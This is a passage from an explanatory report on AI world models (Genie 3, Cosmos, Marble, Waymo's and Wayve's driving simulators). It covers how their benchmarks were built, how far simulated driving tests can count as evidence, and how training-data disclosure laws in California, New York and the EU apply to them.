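Lack of access is a plausible reason that the five benchmarks did not test Genie 3. The public could not use it until the end of January 2026, and MIND, one of the five, came out the following month. But WBench shows that testing Genie 3 was possible by May, so researchers who published later may have decided it wasn't worth the trouble. *iWorld-Bench* (2026) covers 14 models and expresses the hope that it can become "a standard benchmark", but it does not include Genie 3.

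A ranking of open models helps people decide which one to download, but it can't show how good world models are in general. In WorldRoamBench's first-person tests of mechanics, such as collisions, Genie 3 scored 61.5 and Happy Oyster 45.5, while the best open model scored 7.4. Someone who saw only the open models' scores would conclude that the field had made almost no progress on making walls solid. Three open models scored between 35 and 41 in third-person view, but those scores count only the cases in which the models kept track of the character.

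Several Alibaba employees helped create WorldRoamBench. Alibaba makes Happy Oyster, one of the models tested, and Qwen3-VL-PLUS, the AI model that judges parts of the test. Happy Oyster leads the third-person ranking with 70.7, ahead of Genie 3 with 61.9, although Genie 3 has a slightly higher average across the four scores, at 73.8 compared with 73.3. Happy Oyster ranks first because WorldRoamBench multiplies each average by the share of cases in which the model kept the character trackable, which is 96% for Happy Oyster and 84% for Genie 3. The rule is reasonable, since a game is unplayable if its character keeps vanishing, but employees of one competitor helped choose it.

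Staff at the Chinese company Meituan co-wrote WBench, which includes two models that Meituan made or helped to make. Ying and colleagues checked their automatic scores against the judgements of 400 people, and the rankings matched closely, but each check covered only four to six models.

Access has improved since these tests. Google now offers Genie 4 to developers, so researchers can test it with ordinary software instead of a browser. But they still depend on Google to keep the same version available. *WorldFoundry* distinguishes results that are only diagnostic, results comparable with a benchmark's, and complete reproductions. A complete reproduction is impossible once the company has replaced the model. Researchers face a different obstacle at World Labs, which bans benchmarking.

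### Safety tests before release

Researchers testing Genie 3 for the two benchmarks could see only what its web page showed any user. Outside evaluators of language models have had much better access. In late 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, and its US counterpart tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published reports on their biological and cyber capabilities, among other things. In 2026, METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read its agents' raw reasoning.

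Google DeepMind's announcements of Genie 3 include no results from an outside safety test before release, though one may have taken place in private. World models may get less outside safety testing because their risks are less direct. A generated street, for example, may look harmless and become dangerous only when someone relies on it to decide whether a car is safe.

### How Waymo and Wayve generate rare situations

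Self-driving companies need simulation because serious accidents are rare. In a report on the British company Wayve, the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International says that a crash happens about once every 535,000 miles in the United States, and that 0.064% of crashes involve a tree. At those rates, a car would hit a tree about once every 836 million miles. Waymo, Google's sister company, says its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, which is about a quarter of that distance.

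In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator built on Genie 3. Genie 3 had already learned from ordinary video how many things look and move, including things that Waymo's cars have never met. Waymo then trained it further to produce the signals its cars receive, from both cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can control the result in three ways:

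- Driving: they change what the car does, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way.
- Layout: they change the road, the traffic lights or the behaviour of other road users.
- Language: they describe a change in words, such as snow on a tropical street, or ask for a completely new scene.

Waymo wants a generative model because of a limit in an older kind of simulator, which reconstructs a scene from the recording of a real drive. If the simulated car takes a very different route, the picture breaks down because no camera recorded that view. Waymo's model generates the missing parts, which makes more tests possible, but part of each test is then the model's prediction.

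Waymo says its simulator has generated scenes with a tornado, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. It can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded in the same place.

Wayve trains world models on driving data. The Decoder reported that the first, GAIA-1, used 4,700 hours of driving in London. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor that covers Britain, the United States and Germany. Engineers specify the car's own movement, the other road users, the surroundings and the road, and the model generates matching video for several cameras. They can keep the road the same and add a car that pulls out.

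GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters and was trained on about ten times as much data as its predecessor, according to EVMagz. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that in early studies its simulated tests closely mirrored real driving results, and that the model reduced the rejection rate of synthetic tests fivefold. An assessor would need figures to judge how closely the results matched. They would also want to examine the rejected tests, because if staff reject scenes in which people behave oddly, they may remove the cases that a car most needs to practise.

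### The pedestrian who always gives a warning

A simulator can look perfectly realistic and still be wrong about how people behave. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second) towards a person at the kerb, who will step out when the car is 15 metres away. The car takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, so it needs about 21 metres to stop.

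1. In the simulator, pedestrians always turn towards the road one second before they step out. The car notices the turn from 29 metres away, brakes and stops with 8 metres to spare.
2. On a real street, the person is looking at a phone and steps out without turning. The car begins to react at 15 metres and hits the person at about 32 kilometres per hour.

Suppose one real pedestrian in 500 gives no warning. The car would meet about 20 of them in 10,000 real encounters but none in 10,000 simulated ones, because the simulator never produces the behaviour that causes the accident. The car could therefore pass every simulated test, and another million simulated encounters would not reveal the fault.

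This error could arise because most pedestrians in driving footage behave predictably, and a world model may learn too little from the few who don't. Engineers can also introduce it when they specify how other road users should behave.

The problem gets worse if a company trains and tests the car in the same simulator. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo's driving system will train on unusual situations in these worlds. Waymo also says simulating such situations creates "a more rigorous safety benchmark". In the pedestrian example, the car would learn during training that it can wait for people to turn, and would then pass a test in which they always turn.

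Some programs search for the traffic behaviour most likely to make a self-driving car fail, but Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* that the results are often unrealistic. A car trained on pedestrians who constantly leap into the road might brake for everyone at a bus stop. The researchers, some of whom work at the self-driving company Waabi, instead turn ordinary traffic scenes into dangerous ones while trying to keep the behaviour realistic.

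### What an assessor needs to know

Someone who has to decide whether the simulated tests count as evidence would need at least three kinds of information.

| Information | Use in the pedestrian example | What Waymo gives in its announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Training coverage | Whether the training data included enough people who step out without warning, in places like those where the car will drive | Genie 3 learned from an "extremely large and diverse set of videos" |
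| Error against real logs | How often, and how suddenly, people step out in the simulator and in recordings of real drives | Nothing |
| Known failures | Which simulated situations should not count as evidence | Long simulations are harder to keep stable |

Describing the training data as large and diverse doesn't show which situations it covers. That description is also hard to reconcile with WBench, where Ying and colleagues describe Genie 3's training data as gameplay video. DeepMind's announcement doesn't make clear which description is right. The answer matters for driving because pedestrians in video games follow rules that a programmer wrote.

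The training data also has to cover the kinds of places where the model will be used. GAIA-1 was trained only on data from London, so an assessor would have had good reason to distrust it on a German motorway. The assessor could not have spotted this problem from the total hours of data without knowing where it was recorded.

The comparison with real logs should use drives the model did not train on, because a model can reproduce a familiar recording and still fail on a new one. The company also has to report dangerous situations separately, because an overall figure can hide errors in them. In the example, the simulator is right about 499 of every 500 pedestrians, so overall agreement would be 99.8%.

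The simulator is most useful where real data is scarce, but its accuracy is also hardest to check there. For the rarest events, there may be no logs to compare. Waymo can show that its simulated elephant looks convincing, but it has probably never recorded a real one with lidar. It could compare simulated and real lidar signals for animals its cars have recorded, such as dogs or horses, and tell the assessor how far it is extrapolating.

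### Rules for simulation as evidence

The EU already has rules for evidence from simulated tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its annex on compliance assessment concerns the credibility of the "virtual toolchain", the software a manufacturer uses for these tests. It sets out the parts of a credibility assessment, the accompanying documents and how the manufacturer should organise them.

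*Digital Twin Qualification*, a page by Validas, which markets help with such assessments, summarises Part 4 as requiring simulations to represent real conditions reliably and accurately. It mentions both verification and validation. Verification tests whether the software works as its developers intended, for example by checking the code and calculations. Validation compares the simulation's results with reality.

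Verification is less informative for a world model than for a conventional simulator. In a conventional simulator, an assessor may be able to find the lines of code that determine when a pedestrian steps out. In a world model, that behaviour is in the weights, so the simulated pedestrians could behave wrongly even if the code has no errors. Assessors therefore have to rely mostly on validation, which corresponds to the second row of the table, error against real logs. They would probably also have to ask about training coverage, because validation in one city is weak evidence of accuracy in another where the model was trained on less traffic.

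The European Commission wrote these rules in 2022, before DeepMind announced the first Genie, and amended them in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. Experts from the member states and industry have helped to interpret the original regulation. CCAM's *Interpretation of EU Regulation on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems* describes the resulting guidance, which has six appendices of examples and other resources.

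The regulation also requires manufacturers to report certain events after their vehicles are on the road. These reports could reveal a faulty simulator, but only after people have been put at risk. For example, if real cars keep having near misses with pedestrians that the simulated tests did not predict, the authority has a reason to question the tests.

Similar rules exist or are being prepared elsewhere. A UN regulation on systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible has an annex on the credibility of virtual tests. UNECE's *ADS* (July 2024) proposed international provisions for automated driving systems.

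Under the EU rules, an approval authority can learn things that the public doesn't. According to a UK government memorandum on what the regulation means for Northern Ireland, the regulation specifies the information a manufacturer must provide when it applies for approval. The manufacturer gives this information to the authority and doesn't have to include it in a launch post. If Waymo sought EU approval and relied on simulated tests, it would have to document its simulator's accuracy, even if it published no error figures. Its announcement concerns a service in US cities, where the EU regulation doesn't apply.

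This private channel works only if the manufacturer has the information. Waymo and DeepMind share a parent company, so Waymo may be able to find out what Genie 3 was trained on. An independent carmaker that built a simulator on Genie 4 would have to ask Google. If it used Nvidia's Cosmos instead, it could download the weights and measure the errors itself, but it still couldn't tell an assessor where all the training videos came from.

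## Which disclosure laws reach a world model

Unlike a carmaker, a legislature can force Nvidia to name the owners of the videos used to train Cosmos. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose information about their models. Whether one of these laws covers a particular world model depends mainly on what the model produces, how much compute was used to train it and who can use it.

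### Who has to comply with California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, deals only with training data. It applies to anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for the public, according to the full text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*). A system is generative if it can produce synthetic content, "such as text, images, video, and audio", that emulates its training data. The developer must post documentation about the training data on its own website before Californians can use the system, even if it is free. The duty also covers systems released since January 2022.

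The law has no minimum company size, so it applies to a two-person startup as well as to Google. Fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does. A startup that fine-tunes Cosmos in this way on recordings from its own robots and offers the result to the public would have to describe those recordings. It couldn't describe Nvidia's training videos, but the law requires developers to describe only the data they used themselves.

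The three exemptions cover systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in US airspace, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. Self-driving cars and robots have no such exemption.

According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, the bill was meant to help Californians make informed decisions about the AI systems they buy and use. Privacy groups and the Concept Art Association supported it. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it.

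The definition clearly covers Genie 3, which generates video. It doesn't list 3D scenes like Marble's, but its examples follow the words "such as", so the list is open-ended, and Marble also generates a panorama as a step in making each scene. The law doesn't cover Waymo's simulator as long as Waymo keeps it for its own engineers. A JEPA is the hardest case because the vectors it predicts are probably not "content" in the ordinary sense.

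### Twelve items and two sets of answers

California's AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers at least twelve items. In *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law firm Goodwin compared early statements from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that neither company had named a single dataset. The table uses OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* and the parts of Anthropic's statement that Goodwin and the newsletter writer Tyler Johnston quote or describe.

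| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | Public data, third-party partners, users, trainers and researchers | Public web pages gathered by a crawler, third-party providers, users |
| 2. How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world | An entry of its own |
| 3. Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
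| 4. Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual material | Text, images, human preferences, safety and adversarial data |
| 5. Copyright, trademarks and patents | Some data may be under copyright, and some is in the public domain | Some may be subject to other people's rights, and some is in the public domain |
| 6. Bought or licensed | Access through partnerships | Commercial arrangements with providers |
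| 7. Personal information | May be included | "Incidentally" present in web data |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | May be included | May be included if it is in the web pages or acquired data |
| 9. Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques", and steps to reduce personal information | Tools that obscure sensitive data where appropriate |
| 10. Collection period | From about 2018, still continuing | Varies by model, with a pointer to the system cards |
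| 11. Date of first use | 2021 | No date |
| 12. Synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's statement is under 300 words and covers all its systems together, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra learned from different data than an image generator did. OpenAI gives 2021 as the year it first used its datasets, though it had trained GPT-2 by 2019 and GPT-3 by 2020. It may have meant only the datasets behind systems released since 2022, which are the systems the law covers.

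Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues that Anthropic's statement does not meet the law's minimum requirements. The statement refers readers to the system cards for the data collection period, but he could not find that period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. He also points out that the statement omits both the books Anthropic bought and scanned and the pirated books revealed in court. Anthropic could reply that its general categories cover both, since the law requires only a high-level summary.

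Johnston is right that "billions of tokens" gives readers very little information. He estimates that the figure is too low by four to six orders of magnitude. The lower end is plausible, because Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about four orders of magnitude above one billion. The upper end would mean a quadrillion tokens, or 67 times as many as Llama 3. His claim that the statement is almost certainly AI-generated is weaker than he suggests. It rests mainly on a detector that wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, and that error rate is not the probability that a machine wrote this text. He considers Anthropic's statement perhaps the best among its peers, and finds those of OpenAI and xAI similarly vague.

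World Labs and Runway both offer generative models to the public, so AB 2013 should apply to them too. World Labs' terms of service let it train on customers' content, which already partly answers the first item.

Nvidia's 2025 report on Cosmos gives far more detail than OpenAI or Anthropic did under items 3, 4 and 9, but it is just as vague about sources.

### How high is "high-level"?

The legislature did not define "high-level", and Goodwin found no official guidance on how much detail is enough. According to a Conventus Law summary, AB 2013 also has no compliance mechanism and no provision to protect trade secrets. It sets no penalty, so developers can't tell from the law what would happen if their statement were poor. The state's attorney general could presumably use California's general law against unfair business practices.

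In its complaint against the law, Elon Musk's company xAI asked whether a developer could give "the Internet" as a source or might have to list individual collections, such as court websites or the Library of Congress, PPC Land reported. For world models, the first reading would allow Nvidia's phrase about publicly available internet videos, while the second would require Nvidia to name YouTube if the videos came from there.

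Even under the stricter reading, many people could not find out whether a model was trained on their data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok was trained on one of her drawings. She might find a dataset and a collection period to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Someone filmed in the street by a delivery robot would learn even less, perhaps only that the data "may include" personal information.

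### xAI's case against the law

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI has nevertheless posted a statement under the law, according to Johnston.

Its property argument starts from the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Since a Supreme Court decision of 1984, trade secrets can count as property. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, separates two versions of the claim:

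- **Outright taking.** A secret stops being a secret once it is public, so the state destroys it completely. The traditional case is a government that builds a road across someone's land. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won such a claim over a trade secret.
- **Regulatory taking.** The law leaves the company its property but damages it so badly that the effect is the same. Courts weigh the economic harm, the public purpose of the rule, and whether the company could reasonably have expected the information to stay protected when it invested.

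Both versions have the same weakness: AB 2013 requires so little disclosure. If xAI had found an unusually good way to filter data, it could disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. If a summary like OpenAI's satisfies the law, it is hard to see which secret xAI would lose.

xAI is on firmer ground with the older models. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, which companies may accept or refuse. But a company that released a model in 2023 can no longer refuse. Hattingh also grants that the state might meet some of the public interest by having developers report to a regulator instead of to everyone.

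The free-speech argument against AB 2013 is that it forces companies to speak. US courts give states more freedom to require speech connected with a sale than to require other speech. LawAI, a research institute, says a state can usually require a purely factual and uncontroversial disclosure under an especially lenient test. xAI wanted the court to apply a much stricter test.

In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land, he found that xAI had not identified its trade secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

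Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. His example, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), is a customer who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data. He then applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Bernal thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point later but had not shown that it was likely to.

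He also rejected the vagueness complaint for now. He wrote that "high-level summary" may not be clear on its own, but a precise list follows it. A developer can see from the list which topics it must cover, but not whether "the Internet" is an adequate answer to the first.

xAI appealed. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises its main point: the lower court had accepted that "consumer curiosity" is not a sufficient reason to compel speech, yet had let the law stand because California might find a better reason later. In July the state replied that transparency for the public is "an important governmental interest", as Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reported. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for free speech, took the state's side in a brief described in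 the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argued that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems and that transparency laws can break this monopoly.

Nine days before the hearing, the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, decided a case about California's climate disclosure laws. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements*, the judges ruled that California may require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The state probably may not require them to report the emissions of suppliers and customers, because that information concerns other people's conduct.

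Most of AB 2013 is on the safe side of this line, because a developer chooses, buys, cleans and uses its own training data. On copyright and personal information, a developer has to state only whether its datasets include *any* such material. A company that has copied millions of videos can safely answer yes, even if, as xAI could argue, the answer depends on what other people put online.

*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November. Popular AI reported that they had not published a decision by 28 November. A win for California would leave the law in force but would not necessarily improve the statements, because nobody has yet asked the court whether OpenAI's statement is detailed enough.

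### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which are roughly what this comparison calls foundation models. Its rules for them began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

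Every developer of such a model has four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation for the authorities. This includes the architecture, the number of parameters, the origin of the data, the training compute and the energy used.
2. Give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training content on the Commission's form.

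The first duty covers most of what Google withholds about Genie 3, but regulators receive the documentation on request and must keep it confidential. Only the fourth duty produces a public document about training data.

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many different tasks. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission gave a more practical test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text. The test is only indicative, so a model can pass it and still be too narrow, or fail it and still be general enough.

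The compute part of this test excludes very few commercial models. A hundred Nvidia H100 chips, each running at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, reach the threshold of 10²³ FLOP in about a month. Some research models are just below it, including Genie 1, whose dynamics model took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. The largest version of Meta's RoboJEPA took 9.5 × 10²² FLOP. Counting the compute for its separately trained encoder might bring the total above 10²³, but RoboJEPA still generates none of the outputs on the Commission's list.

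Developers that release a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Shoosmiths' *EU Releases Template for AI Training Data Transparency* confirms that the rules cover both proprietary and open-source models. This division makes sense for Cosmos or HY-World 2.0, because their weights do not reveal the training data.

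Tencent seems to keep users in the EU from downloading HY-World 2.0. The Act applies only to models that a developer places on the EU market, so if the restriction works, Europeans may lose both the model and the right to a summary of its data.

### How good are the public summaries?

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) write in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the summaries are meant to help people exercise their rights, especially under copyright and data protection law. For its *GPAI Training Transparency* project, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has found 80 of these summaries and graded 64 from A+ to F, with one grade for transparency and one for usefulness.

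| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Hy3 | Tencent | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the form calls for a list of the websites that supplied the most data. OpenAI listed kinds of site instead. Anthropic (2026) did much the same for Claude Opus 5, listing technical documentation, reference works and mathematics sites, along with top-level domains "such as .com, .org, and .net". A photographer can't tell from a top-level domain whether Anthropic copied her website.

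But Anthropic did state on the form that its crawler collected data for Opus 5 from March 2024 to July 2026. Johnston had looked for the collection period in Anthropic's California statement and in the card for an earlier model, and did not find it in either. A fixed question with its own box seems harder to avoid than a general request for a summary.

The AI Accountability Lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. Four are IBM's recent Granite models, although IBM had the highest score ever in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM may have put the summaries somewhere the researchers did not look, and they say finding the documents was their greatest difficulty. The list also includes the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, and several models from Google's Gemini Robotics series, so the researchers think the requirement covers models made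 for robots too.

No Genie, Marble, Cosmos or Runway model appears on any of the Lab's lists, though some could still have a summary. Nvidia and Tencent, at least, know how to complete the form, because both have done so for their language models.

### Stricter duties for the largest models

The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to notify the Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. These duties would produce much of the information missing from the safety rows for Genie 3 and Marble, though regulators would again receive most of it.

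California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Its strictest duties also require the developer and its affiliates to have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company has to:

- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' part in them
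- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger

SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to resemble SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois' SB 315 also covers frontier models, so whether it applies to a world model will depend on how it defines a frontier model.

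Hattingh expects SB 53 and the RAISE Act to survive a challenge like xAI's more easily than AB 2013. Both laws concern dangers of obvious public interest, and both let companies withhold trade secrets. The trade-secret exemption also gives companies a way to publish less.

These laws' definitions of danger fit language models better than world models. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That covers a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, but not a driving simulator in which pedestrians always look before they step into the road, because the cars trained in it would injure people in separate incidents.

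### Which law covers which model

The table shows whether each law covers GPT-6 Astra, Marble, the first Cosmos models, and a JEPA of RoboJEPA's size that generates neither text nor images.

| Law | GPT-6 Astra | Marble | Cosmos (2025) | JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013: training-data statement | Yes | Very probably | Very probably | Probably not |
| AI Act: public summary | Yes | Uncertain | Probably, by August 2027 | Probably not |
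| AI Act: technical documentation | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably not |
| AI Act: duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Almost certainly | Uncertain | Uncertain | No |
| SB 53 (California) | Almost certainly | Very unlikely | No | No |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Almost certainly | Very unlikely | No | No |

OpenAI does not publish Astra's training compute, so three of Astra's cells are not a plain "yes". It did disclose using more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if these were only as fast as the older H100, they would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ in a month.

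Whether the Act covers Marble depends on its compute and its classification, and both are unknown. World Labs has published no compute figure, although a company that has raised more than a billion dollars could easily have used 10²³ FLOP. The classification is harder to determine because Marble can turn text into a panorama, which is an image, but customers pay for the 3D scene, and the Commission's guidelines do not mention 3D scenes. If one network produces the panorama and another builds the scene, the Act might cover only the first. World Labs could also argue that building scenes is a single task, however many kinds of scene Marble can build.

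SB 53 and the RAISE Act almost certainly do not apply to World Labs, because reaching their threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken about 100,000 H100s running for a month. If World Labs ever trains a model with that much compute, it will probably face the full set of duties in SB 53, because AMD's revenue now counts as affiliate revenue.

Based on Nvidia's hardware figures, the whole first Cosmos family used at most about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (10,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second). A single Cosmos model would have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only if it used more than about a third of this maximum. The largest model might have, but Nvidia does not say how it divided the compute among the models. All the models together are well below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the two state laws.

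Technical documentation is marked "uncertain" for a different reason. Nvidia released the first Cosmos models under a licence it wrote itself, which the Commission might not accept as free and open source. Cosmos 3 has a better claim to the exemption because it uses a Linux Foundation licence. But because Cosmos 3 was released in June 2026, Nvidia can't wait until August 2027 to publish its public summary.

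The JEPA falls outside every law in the table, mostly because of its output. However, neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's own definition requires a model to produce text or pictures, so a much larger JEPA could fall under either. RoboJEPA's training compute would have to grow about a thousandfold to reach SB 53's threshold. AB 2013 has no compute threshold, so growth alone would not bring the JEPA under it.

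Adding a part that turns the vectors into something people can see or read could bring a JEPA under AB 2013. If AMI Labs attached a language model to a JEPA so that a pair of smart glasses could describe a room, and sold the glasses in California, the law would probably apply to the combined system. AMI would then have to summarise the training data, including any recordings of patients or passers-by. If it sold the same JEPA only inside a factory robot, it could use the same recordings without having to publish anything about them.

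## Proposed disclosure standards

Several proposals would go further than current disclosure laws. Some call for developers to provide documents, and others call for parts of the model itself. A third group concerns safety practice, and a fourth would let outsiders inspect the company.

### From datasheets to NIST's templates

Most proposals for disclosure documents go back to two ideas from 2018. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet explains why and how its creators collected the data, what it contains and which uses to avoid. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru, proposed the model card, which was meant to show, among other things, how well a model works for different groups of people. Developers have since adapted the model card in different ways, so two companies' cards can be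 hard to compare.

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) proposed that developers publish reports in a standard format at regular intervals. More than 85 internet and telecommunications companies already publish transparency reports, for example on government requests for user data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* described the company reports it published as "rudimentary" versions of the proposed reports.

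The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, has worked out the disclosure fields in the most detail. It published its *Extended Outline* in September 2025 and a full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), in July 2026. The draft has one template for datasets and one for models. A "default profile" divides each template into smaller fields and marks them as required, recommended or optional.

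The templates are voluntary, but a developer that claims to follow them must fill in the required fields. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and has described the next revision as possibly final. It will then submit the document to a US committee that can propose it to ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, whose members could change or reject it.

The draft applies to any type of AI model, so it would cover a JEPA. It does not cover complete AI systems, which can combine several models with other software. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on systems after reading the outline, according to CADE Project's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Amironesei and Dunietz reply that documentation of whole systems is not yet mature enough to standardise. Leaving out systems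 creates a large gap for robots, because an emergency stop is part of the system but not the model.

### Two definitions of an open model

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), published by the Linux Foundation, ranks models by which components the developer has released:

- **Class III, Open Model:** the weights, the architecture and basic documentation
- **Class II, Open Tooling:** also the full training code and the tests used to measure performance
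- **Class I, Open Science:** also the raw training data, a detailed research paper and copies of the model saved during training

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, sets a single threshold instead. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) explains that an April 2024 draft of its Open Source AI Definition drew on 11 of the framework's components. The final version, from October 2024, requires the code and weights but not the training data. The developer must describe the data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and list the data that others can download or buy.

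A company with private recordings from people's homes could meet the Open Source AI Definition by describing the recordings thoroughly. To reach Class I, it would have to release them, which would expose the people recorded. For that kind of data, it is probably better to require a thorough description than a release.

Nvidia's first Cosmos models would fail the Open Source AI Definition because Nvidia has not listed the sources of its videos. Tencent's HY-World 2.0 would probably fail it too, because Tencent has described the data incompletely and appears to ban users in the EU.

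Neither scheme includes a way to enforce it, but other bodies can adopt them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the Model Openness Framework as its reference. The paper recommends using the framework as a common vocabulary rather than a pass-or-fail test.

### Safety reports with and without training data

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed a law that would require only the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks, certify that they follow it, and publish a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would apply. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, has since made part of this proposal law.

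The company's second proposal, Anthropic (2026), would also require developers to publish a risk report every six months, and would set penalties that grow with a developer's revenue. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report and publish a review of it. The proposal covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Like SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, these categories fit language models better than world models. Neither proposal would require developers to publish anything about their training data.

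Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2026. Jacobs's office pointed out in its announcement, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), that the public generally can't find out what data foundation models were trained on.

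The bill would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, a year to write detailed rules. Developers would have to publish a summary of their data sources, a broad description of the data's size and composition, the computing power used and evaluation results. The information would appear on the developers' websites and, in machine-readable form, on a central FTC page.

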